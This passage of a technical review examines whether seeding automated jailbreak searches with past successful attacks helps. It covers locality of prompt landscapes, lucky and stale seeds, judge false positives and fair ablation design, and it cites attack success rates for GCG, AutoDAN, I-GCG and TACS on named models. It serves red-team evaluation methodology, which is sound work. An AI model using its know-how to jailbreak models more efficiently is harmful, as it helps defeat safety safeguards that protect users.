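*SAGE*, by Zhu and colleagues, gives the most direct measurement of locality among written prompts, but for ordinary tasks rather than attacks. The tasks are Formula, where a model turns descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions; AppWorld, where it completes multi-step errands in simulated apps; and FiNER, where it labels items in financial texts. For each task, *SAGE* fits an exponential curve to the semivariogram, which tracks how quickly scores diverge as prompts become less alike. The fitted range is the distance between prompts at which the implied correlation between their scores falls to 37%.

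| Task | Prompts | Fitted range | Implied correlation at distance 0.1 | Implied correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

A distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between two prompts' numerical representations. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a study of software settings, uses common cut-offs for autocorrelation between neighbours, where 0.5 or more suggests a smoother landscape and 0.2 or less a highly rugged one. By these standards, all three tasks are smooth at distance 0.1, but Formula and AppWorld are highly rugged at 0.3. On those two tasks, a warm start would need rewrites that stay very close to the seed's meaning.

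The sample limits what these figures can show about mutation, because it includes only prompts that ranked in the top two at some stage of an optimisation run. It leaves out the failed rewrites that a tester would also get from mutating a seed, so the scores of a typical rewrite and its parent may be less alike than the scores of these selected prompts. But selection also narrows the spread of scores, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is across all prompts.

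The implied correlations also leave out differences between nearly identical prompts. The fitted curve is

$$\gamma(d)=c_0+c_1\left(1-e^{-d/a}\right)$$

where $a$ is the range and $c_0$ is the part of the variation that remains even at distances near zero. *SAGE* treats $c_0$ as measurement noise and reports only $e^{-d/a}$ as the correlation. As with noise on a random walk, the correlation between measured scores is lower, here by the factor $c_1/(c_0+c_1)$.

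This matters because $c_0$ can include real ruggedness. *SAGE* cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that changes in formatting alone can cause large differences in accuracy. Such changes barely affect a prompt's meaning, so they probably move its numerical representation very little, and their effect would end up in $c_0$. A landscape can therefore be smooth with respect to meaning but rugged with respect to form. A language model that rewrites a prompt usually changes both meaning and form, so even a rewrite that preserves the meaning may change the score.

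### Ruggedness and the choice of search

*SAGE* also compares three ways of improving a prompt. The first repeatedly asks a language model for variations on the best prompt so far. The second is a genetic algorithm that uses a language model to mutate and recombine prompts. The third, which gives the paper its name, uses a team of agents that analyse errors by running code before proposing changes.

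| Task | Variations on the best prompt | Genetic algorithm | Error analysis by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| AppWorld | 78.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| FiNER | 77.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Formula and AppWorld are about equally rugged, but a different method performed best on each. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone does not predict the best strategy, and that the kind of error matters more. They think careful analysis helps with chains of reasoning errors but not with errors specific to one task.

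The evidence for this explanation is weak. The winning margin on Formula is one percentage point, or two of the 200 test questions, and on AppWorld it is about one task out of 168. With three runs per method, such gaps could easily be chance. All three methods also build on the best prompts found so far, so the comparison cannot show whether ruggedness predicts how much this helps. *SAGE* better supports the conclusion that the choice among reasonable methods made little difference, since all three far outperformed the original prompts, which scored between 63.7% and 70.7%.

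*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) applied autocorrelation to prompts for error detection, another ordinary task. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied searches in which a language model rewrites algorithms. It treated each new algorithm as a neighbour of the one the model had produced it from. Across six tasks and six models, the landscapes were rugged, with many local optima, and varied with both the task and the model. So changing the rewriting model can change how useful the same seeds are.

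### What makes a language model a good source of mutations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, tested this effect by giving 15 language models the same seed population on each of eight tasks, two of which were to improve prompts for summarising and simplifying text. Each search bred from the best 20% of its candidates for 30 generations.

The models that improved the candidates most made frequent small gains and gradually concentrated on one region of similar solutions. Weaker models drifted between distant regions, making occasional large gains followed by long periods without progress. The rate at which a model beat the best candidate so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability to solve the task unaided. Part of this link is automatic, because a search that often beats its own record will tend to finish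 with a better one. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result, and it raised the chance of a new record only when the search stayed close to strong candidates.

That favours rewrites that preserve much of a good seed, but it doesn't mean the smallest change is best. A prompt can be a local optimum for one kind of rewrite and still have better neighbours under another. When Yu and colleagues allowed only one kind of mutation at a time, the best template produced by rephrasing worked on 32% of questions, the best from shortening on 23%, and the best from combining two templates on 47%. With all five kinds of mutation, the best template worked on 60%. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN stopped improving when it could recombine prompts only by exchanging whole sentences, but continued when it could also exchange individual words.

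### Locality among attack prompts

A brief literature search found no study that reports autocorrelation, or a fitted range, for attack prompts themselves. The closest is a set of maps by Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Manifold of Failure*. They used the same kind of archive as Rainbow Teaming, but with 625 cells arranged by how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. They began with 100 varied prompts and ran 15,000 rounds of mutation. Judge models scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as failures of the target model.

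| Target model | Cells filled | Filled cells with a failure | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 94% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 64% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0% | 0.50 |

Choosing seeds carefully would matter most for a model like GPT-OSS-20B. On Llama-3-8B, nearly every region contained a successful prompt, so a search could start almost anywhere. On GPT-5-Mini, the search found no successful prompt to use as a seed. On GPT-OSS-20B, successful prompts formed clusters with safe cells mixed in, and Munshi and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's position on the two scales could change the outcome.

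If the failures on GPT-OSS-20B were scattered at random, two adjacent filled cells would have different outcomes about 46% of the time. The maps are public, so one could measure locality on the map by counting how often adjacent filled cells actually differ. This would not measure locality under mutation, because two prompts in adjacent cells can be entirely different texts that happen to claim similar authority and make their requests with similar directness. Each cell also shows only the best prompt found there, so the map omits the weaker prompts that a search would produce along the way.

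One comparison by Yu and colleagues comes closer to testing how mutation affects a strong prompt. They included an earlier method that has ChatGPT rewrite the most successful handwritten template five times, with no feedback from the target model. Across several models, the rewrites were about as effective as the handwritten templates. So rewriting preserved most of the strength on average, as locality requires, but did not increase it until a search selected among the results. The comparison covers only five rewrites of one template, and on the Llama 2 models both methods had success rates too low to differ much.

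## When past successes help, when they mislead, and how to tell

In the best-controlled experiments on warm starts, researchers used images and token suffixes and changed the starting point and little else. The table compares one main example for each kind of input.

| Input and example | Neighbour | Source of seeds | Evidence of locality | Measured gain | Warm start isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
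| Graphs, GRABNEL | A flip that shares one node with the seed's flip | The three best graphs queried so far in the same stage | Successful flips cluster, but nobody compared this with chance | None measured | No |
| Bit strings, OneMax | A string with one bit changed | A string with 100 of 10,000 bits wrong | Perfect by construction | 39% fewer queries to reach the optimum | Yes, by calculation |
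| Images, hybrid attacks | An image with slightly different pixel values | Adversarial images that failed on the target model | Gradients stay similar from step to step | 21% to 76% fewer queries per success | Yes |
| Token suffixes, I-GCG | A suffix with one token replaced | A suffix from an easier request | Indirect, and random edits to a tenth of the characters usually break a suffix | Success up from 54% to 68%, iterations down from 510 to 64 | Yes, but without the cost of the seed |
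| Written prompts, AutoDAN | A language model's rewrite | A handwritten jailbreak | Measured only on ordinary tasks | Success up from 27.3% to 41.5% | Mostly, against another written prompt |

None of the four attack studies measured both locality and the gain from a warm start, and Wan and colleagues measured neither, so it is hard to tell how much of any gain came from locality. Both quantities are known exactly only for OneMax.

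### Conditions for a useful warm start

A warm start saves the most queries when successes are rare and a mutant's score stays close to its parent's. To see how these conditions combine in an invented example, suppose scores are normally distributed, an input succeeds when its score passes a threshold, and the seed is exactly at the threshold. The correlation between the scores of a seed and its mutant is $\rho$. The table gives the average number of queries before the first success for two searches, one that tries a new random input each time and one that tries a new mutant of the seed each time.

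| Share of random inputs that succeed | Random inputs | Mutants, $\rho=0.5$ | Mutants, $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.3% | 44 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.13% | 741 | 24 | 4 |

When about one random input in six succeeds, even an excellent seed saves only four queries. When one in 741 succeeds, a seed saves over 700 queries at either correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the mutants would need only about 300 queries. The relevant correlation is the one for the mutation the search will use.

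*Evolutionary n-level Hypergraph Partitioning with Adaptive Coarsening* (2018) reports a similar contrast on a different problem, dividing a network into parts while cutting few connections. An analysis of the landscapes had suggested that good starting points would matter on some networks. On two networks, the evolutionary search, with or without seeds, soon overtook the quick methods that supplied the seeds. On two others, the search without seeds was ten times worse after 30,000 evaluations than one that used its first 10,000 to make seeds. Using 20,000 evaluations to make seeds brought no further improvement.

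If good candidates are rare, finding the first seeds can also take a large sample. *Genetic Algorithms for Evolution of QWOP Gaits* (2023) evolved ways of running in a video game, and took some starting populations from pools of random candidates. The average best score was about 1 with pools of 50 or 250, no better than with an ordinary random start, but about 35 with a pool of 500. If one random candidate in 500 were good enough to build on, a pool of 50 would have about a 10% chance of containing one, and a pool of 500 about a 63% chance.

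The value of the saving depends on the price of a query. At the prices quoted earlier, 737 queries would cost about four cents on Jev and 91 cents on GPT-5. Neither sum justifies much work for a single attack, but the saving could matter to someone who runs thousands of attacks or faces a strict quota. Friedrich and Wagner recommend seeding especially when evaluations are expensive, although they could not explain from their experiments why it helped on some functions and not others.

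A tester who needs just one working attack can use the whole budget near the best seed. Someone mapping a model's weaknesses needs coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the share of threat categories in which at least one prompt passes a set threshold. With six categories, 40 variants of one jailbreak in a single category give 17% coverage, while one success in each category gives 100%.

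*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a language model that learns to write attacks. Rewarding the model for variety slightly lowered its success on the kinds of cases it had trained on and raised its success on unfamiliar ones. But with other training settings, the same reward made training collapse.

### Lost variety

Seeds can look different and still rely on the same weakness. *PrivMark* (2026) adds small changes to images to stop models that read images and text from leaking private information. A neural network supplied a separate starting change for each image, but 93.6% of the energy (the squared size) of these changes lay along one direction that all the images shared. With equal computation, starting from these changes rather than from none raised the two measures of success by 4 to 8 percentage points. But the paper recommends replacing the network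 with the single shared pattern, which would probably recover most of the gain.

In an evolutionary search, the first sign of this problem is that the distances between candidates shrink within a few generations and most survivors descend from one seed. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) offers a more specific measure for written prompts. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, subtracts the seed's numbers from those of each successful mutant, and averages the distances between these differences. A low average means that the search keeps making the same change. The average can also be low when the prompts descend from very different seeds, so a tester should compare the prompts themselves too.

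When the seeds lie on the wrong hill of a trap function, the sign is instead that separate runs stop at the same score with nearly identical best inputs, while some random starts reach higher scores. In the video-game study, the search with the largest pool, 1,000 candidates, often got stuck at a local maximum and did no better than with 500, possibly for the same reason.

*EMBERS* (2026), a method for testing AI research assistants, tries to prevent such concentration. The more often it has used a seed, the less likely it is to choose that seed again. It is also less likely to choose inputs many mutations away from an original seed, because repeated rewriting can change the intended meaning.

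### Lucky seeds

A chatbot can refuse a prompt one time and comply the next, so a single success is poor evidence that a seed is strong. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and had a judge model score every reply from 0 to 1. The gap between a prompt's highest and lowest scores was at least 0.75 for about a quarter of the prompts, and nearly one in five had scores ranging all the way from 0 to 1.

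The researchers therefore distinguish a prompt's strength, its average score over the ten replies, from its success, its highest score. A log that records only whether a prompt has ever worked measures something close to success. Such a log can be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

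Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts once each. Ten of them work half the time, and the other 990 work 1% of the time. On average, the log will contain five successes from the strong prompts and ten from the weak ones, so two thirds of the past successes come from weak prompts. Sending each of the 15 successful prompts four more times takes 60 queries. If the tester keeps only those that succeed at least once more, an average of 4.7 strong prompts and 0.4 weak ones remain.

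A seed that scored well by luck loses much of its score when the tester queries it again. Weak mutants are a less reliable sign of luck, since strong seeds produce them too.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A search can keep improving its attack score without producing better attacks. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, tracked GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes a chosen opening of the model's reply more likely. On Llama-3-8B, the score kept improving late in the 500-step search, but the attack success rate hardly changed after about step 350. The GCG variant GJO showed the same pattern. In these runs the target opening was only two tokens long, so a suffix could easily improve the score without making the model more likely to complete the forbidden answer.

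Xiao's alternative, TACS, changes which of the 128 candidates the search keeps at each step. It estimates how much further each candidate could be improved at the next step, and gives extra weight to the start of the reply. It also penalises candidates that rank much higher under this method than in a simpler reference ranking. The table shows success rates on 200 test requests.

| Model attacked during the search | GCG | GJO | TACS without look-ahead | TACS without reference ranking | TACS |
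|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.5% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.8% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 74.5% | 77.8% |

Removing the look-ahead lowered success by 15.5 points on Llama 3 and 10.3 points on Llama 2. This suggests that the candidate with the best current score was often a poor one to continue from. Suffixes made on Llama 3 succeeded against seven other models an average of 50.3% of the time with TACS, 40.4% with GJO and 10.6% with GCG. Xiao reports no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

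TACS holds one suffix at a time and does not start from old successes, so these results are evidence about scores rather than about warm starts. They still matter for choosing seeds, because a suffix from step 500 may have a better score than one from step 350 without working any more often. A tester should therefore rank old suffixes by confirmed successes. Checking success at regular intervals during the search would also show when the score rises while the success rate stays flat.

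A surrogate can mislead a search in the same way. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) tested images that attackers optimise on local models and then send to a different target. The images fooled the local models almost immediately, while their success rate on the target was still low and rising, so stopping then would have been too early. Against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten iterations, but the local score kept improving until the end, so an attacker who waited for that score to level off would have missed the peak.

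With chatbots, the error can also come from the judge that decides whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose 1% of prompts really work, and the judge recognises 90% of them but also accepts 5% of the failures. The measured rate is then 5.85%, and 85% of the apparent successes are false. A warm start from these prompts would mostly produce new prompts that fool the judge.

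If most of the recorded successes are the judge's mistakes, a second judge or a human reader can expose this by rejecting them. Each kind of attack needs its own check, because judges make different errors on different kinds of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that gibberish suffixes may produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

### Stale seeds

Developers keep retraining their models, so an old attack may no longer work. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models in the same family tended to be less vulnerable. Attacks also sometimes failed on small models because the models did not follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave incoherent answers, so a prompt that fails on a small model may still be a good seed for a larger one.

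A newer model can be easier to attack than its predecessor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models using tree search, which repeatedly refines a prompt, and single attempts at persuasion. Fable 5.1, the newest, gave a harmful reply to 8.19% of attempts, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. With persuasion alone, the rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Prompts that failed on Fable 5 could therefore have been worth retrying on Fable 5.1.

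When seeds are stale, most of their scores drop together soon after a model update. Many scores can also drop when a tester repeats the queries if the original successes were lucky. If the old version of the model is still available, the tester can easily tell the two causes apart by rerunning the seeds on it, since stale seeds will still work there and lucky ones will do poorly on both versions.

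Angell and colleagues offer a way to predict whether seeds will still work on a different model. Among 20 open models, a prompt's strength on one model best predicted its success on another when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. However, the researchers measured similarity on harmless prompts so that refusals would not affect it. Two versions of a model could therefore score as nearly identical even if the newer one had been retrained to refuse the old attacks.

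A seed that now scores badly may still be worth keeping. An old solution can lose almost all of its score and still be one change away from success, as happens on LeadingOnes.

### Why a failed seeded search is weak evidence of robustness

When a seeded search finds nothing new, mutations of certain old attacks have failed against the target model, but the model may still be vulnerable to inputs those mutations rarely or never produce. Rainbow Teaming, for example, found many successful prompts after retraining had blocked nearly all the old ones.

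The choice of attack method can hide weaknesses in the same way. The red-team study found that different models were most vulnerable to different attacks. On Fable 5, persuasion alone had a success rate of 0.42%, but the rate was 2.72% with tree search included.

Even the region near the seeds may be less safe than it looks. Suppose a tester tries 300 independent mutants and all fail. If each had a 1% chance of success, this would happen 4.9% of the time, so the result barely rules out a 1% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 392 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Mutants in a real search also share ancestors, so 300 of them provide less evidence than 300 independent attempts.

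A failed seeded search is more useful for checking whether a fix blocks a known attack and its variations than for showing broader robustness. To support a broader claim, a tester would also need random starts, seeds from unrelated attacks, and separate results for each category of harm. A successful search doesn't need this breadth, because one confirmed attack proves that a weakness exists.

### Other explanations for a gain

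Old inputs can be good starting points simply because they are valid. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, attacked models that assess loan applications, network traffic, software and web addresses. Inputs of these kinds have to obey strict rules. In a loan application, for example, the regular payment $I$ must satisfy

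$$I=\frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

where $L$ is the amount of the loan, $R$ is the interest rate per period and $T$ is the number of payments. Four random numbers will almost never satisfy this equation. The rules also defeated a standard gradient attack, which fooled a neural network on 22.2% of the applications but never with a valid one.

The researchers' evolutionary attack, MoEvA2, therefore fills its first population with copies of the original input, which already satisfies the rules. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than starting from random examples. This benefit does not require strong attacks to be near one another, because the original input is not an attack. Handwritten jailbreaks may have a similar advantage over random text, since they are already readable and contain a suitable place for the request.

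A warm start can also look efficient because the results leave out some of the work. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* examined an image attack that used four local models and needed an average of 1,242 queries to the target. Square Attack, which does not need local models, took 2,317. The paper then tried adversarial images made on the same four models and ran Square Attack only where those images failed. This simpler method averaged 117 queries, so the more elaborate attack had made poor use of its main advantage, the local models.

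If a warm-started search tries 50 prompts, some of its success may also come from having 50 chances. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B up to 50 times each, with a setting that made the replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model. The two results are not strictly comparable, because they used different judges and many of the requests were not clearly harmful.

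### A fair test

Comparing four versions of an attack, called arms, would distinguish between these explanations. All four should have the same target model, judge and total number of queries, and the three that run a search should use the same search method. The results in the table are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Arm | What it does | Successes on 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Searches from new random candidates | 20 |
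| Unmutated top seeds | Sends the strongest past inputs again without changing them | 45 |
| Mutants of random past inputs | Searches from mutants of past inputs chosen regardless of score | 35 |
| Mutants of top seeds | Searches from mutants of the strongest past inputs | 60 |

Here, mutants of top seeds beat a random start by 40 requests, and most studies would report only that total. Mutants of random past inputs account for 15 of the 40, which is the benefit of starting from valid, realistic inputs whatever their scores. The other 25 come from choosing strong seeds, and only this part supports the assumption that inputs near a strong attack tend to be strong too. When the seeds come from other requests, this gain also depends on attacks transferring between requests.

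Comparing mutants of the top seeds with the unmutated seeds shows how much mutation and search add. In this example, the unmutated seeds solve 45 requests through transfer and repeated tries, and mutation and search add 15. If the target model always gives the same answer to the same input, sending a seed twice is pointless, so the unmutated arm should move down the list of past inputs instead.

If the randomly chosen past inputs come from the log of an earlier evolutionary search, many will already be strong, because the search bred them from its best candidates. Comparing them with top seeds would then understate the value of choosing strong seeds.

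A comparison at equal total queries must count the queries used to make and rank the seeds. Suppose each request is limited to 1,000 queries, and 50 requests will share a log of past inputs that took 10,000 queries to build. Each request's share of those 10,000 is 200, which leaves 800 new queries for every arm that uses the log. Comparing all the arms after 800 new queries shows how good the starting points are. Giving the random start its full 1,000 shows whether reusing old inputs helps enough to justify the queries used to build the log.

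One run on a small set of requests is not enough. A tester would need about 190 requests per arm, if the results were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success from 54% to 68%, as in the I-GCG ablation. Using the same requests in every arm would usually reduce this number. Some of the repeated runs should also use new sets of seeds, because ten runs from one set show how much results vary with the randomness of the search but not with the choice of seeds.

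The test should use requests, and if possible target models, that played no part in making or ranking the seeds. Otherwise, seeds that ranked highly by luck on certain requests would benefit from the same luck in the test. Results can also reverse on new targets, as they did when the reward for variety lowered success on familiar cases and raised it on unfamiliar ones.

### When a seed pays for itself

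If a seed takes $C$ iterations to make and saves $s$ iterations on each later request, it yields a net saving once there are more than $C/s$ later requests. In the ablation of I-GCG, the warm start cut the average from 510 iterations to 64, a saving of 446. If the seed took 1,000 iterations to make, the net saving would begin with the third later request, because two would save 892 iterations and three would save 1,338.

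The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, because *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* does not report how many steps it took to find its seed. In a test on one request, its method of replacing several tokens at once converged in about 400 steps, while plain GCG took about 2,000. Reusing the seed would save steps overall from the first later request if finding it took 400 steps, and from the fifth if it took 2,000.

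The saving of 446 is also uncertain because both averages appear to include only successful attacks. Papers commonly report efficiency this way. *MoCo-EA* (2026), for example, gives the average number of generations for an evolutionary image attack over its successes alone. Such averages can show a saving where none exists. Suppose an ordinary search solves five easy requests in 100 iterations each and five hard ones in 900 each, for an average of 500. A seeded search solves the easy requests in 100 iterations each but fails on all the hard ones. Its average is 100, which looks like a saving of 400, although it was no faster on any request it solved.

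In the I-GCG ablation, the ordinary search solved 27 of the 50 requests and the seeded one solved 34, so both must have solved at least 11 of the same requests. In the extreme case where they shared only 11, the ordinary search could have taken 800 iterations on each of the 16 requests that it alone solved, which would leave an average of 88 for the shared ones. If the seeded search took 64 on those, it saved only 24 iterations per request, and a seed that took 1,000 iterations to produce would not save iterations overall until the 42nd request. This is unlikely, because a seed that helps on hard requests should also help on most easy ones, but it is consistent with the averages.

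Including failures gives a more useful estimate. The paper used a limit of 1,000 iterations for a competition. If the same limit applied here and every failed search reached it, the ordinary search would have used an average of 735 iterations per request and the seeded search 364. The saving would be about 372 iterations per request instead of 446, and a seed that took 1,000 iterations to find would still produce a net saving from the third later request.
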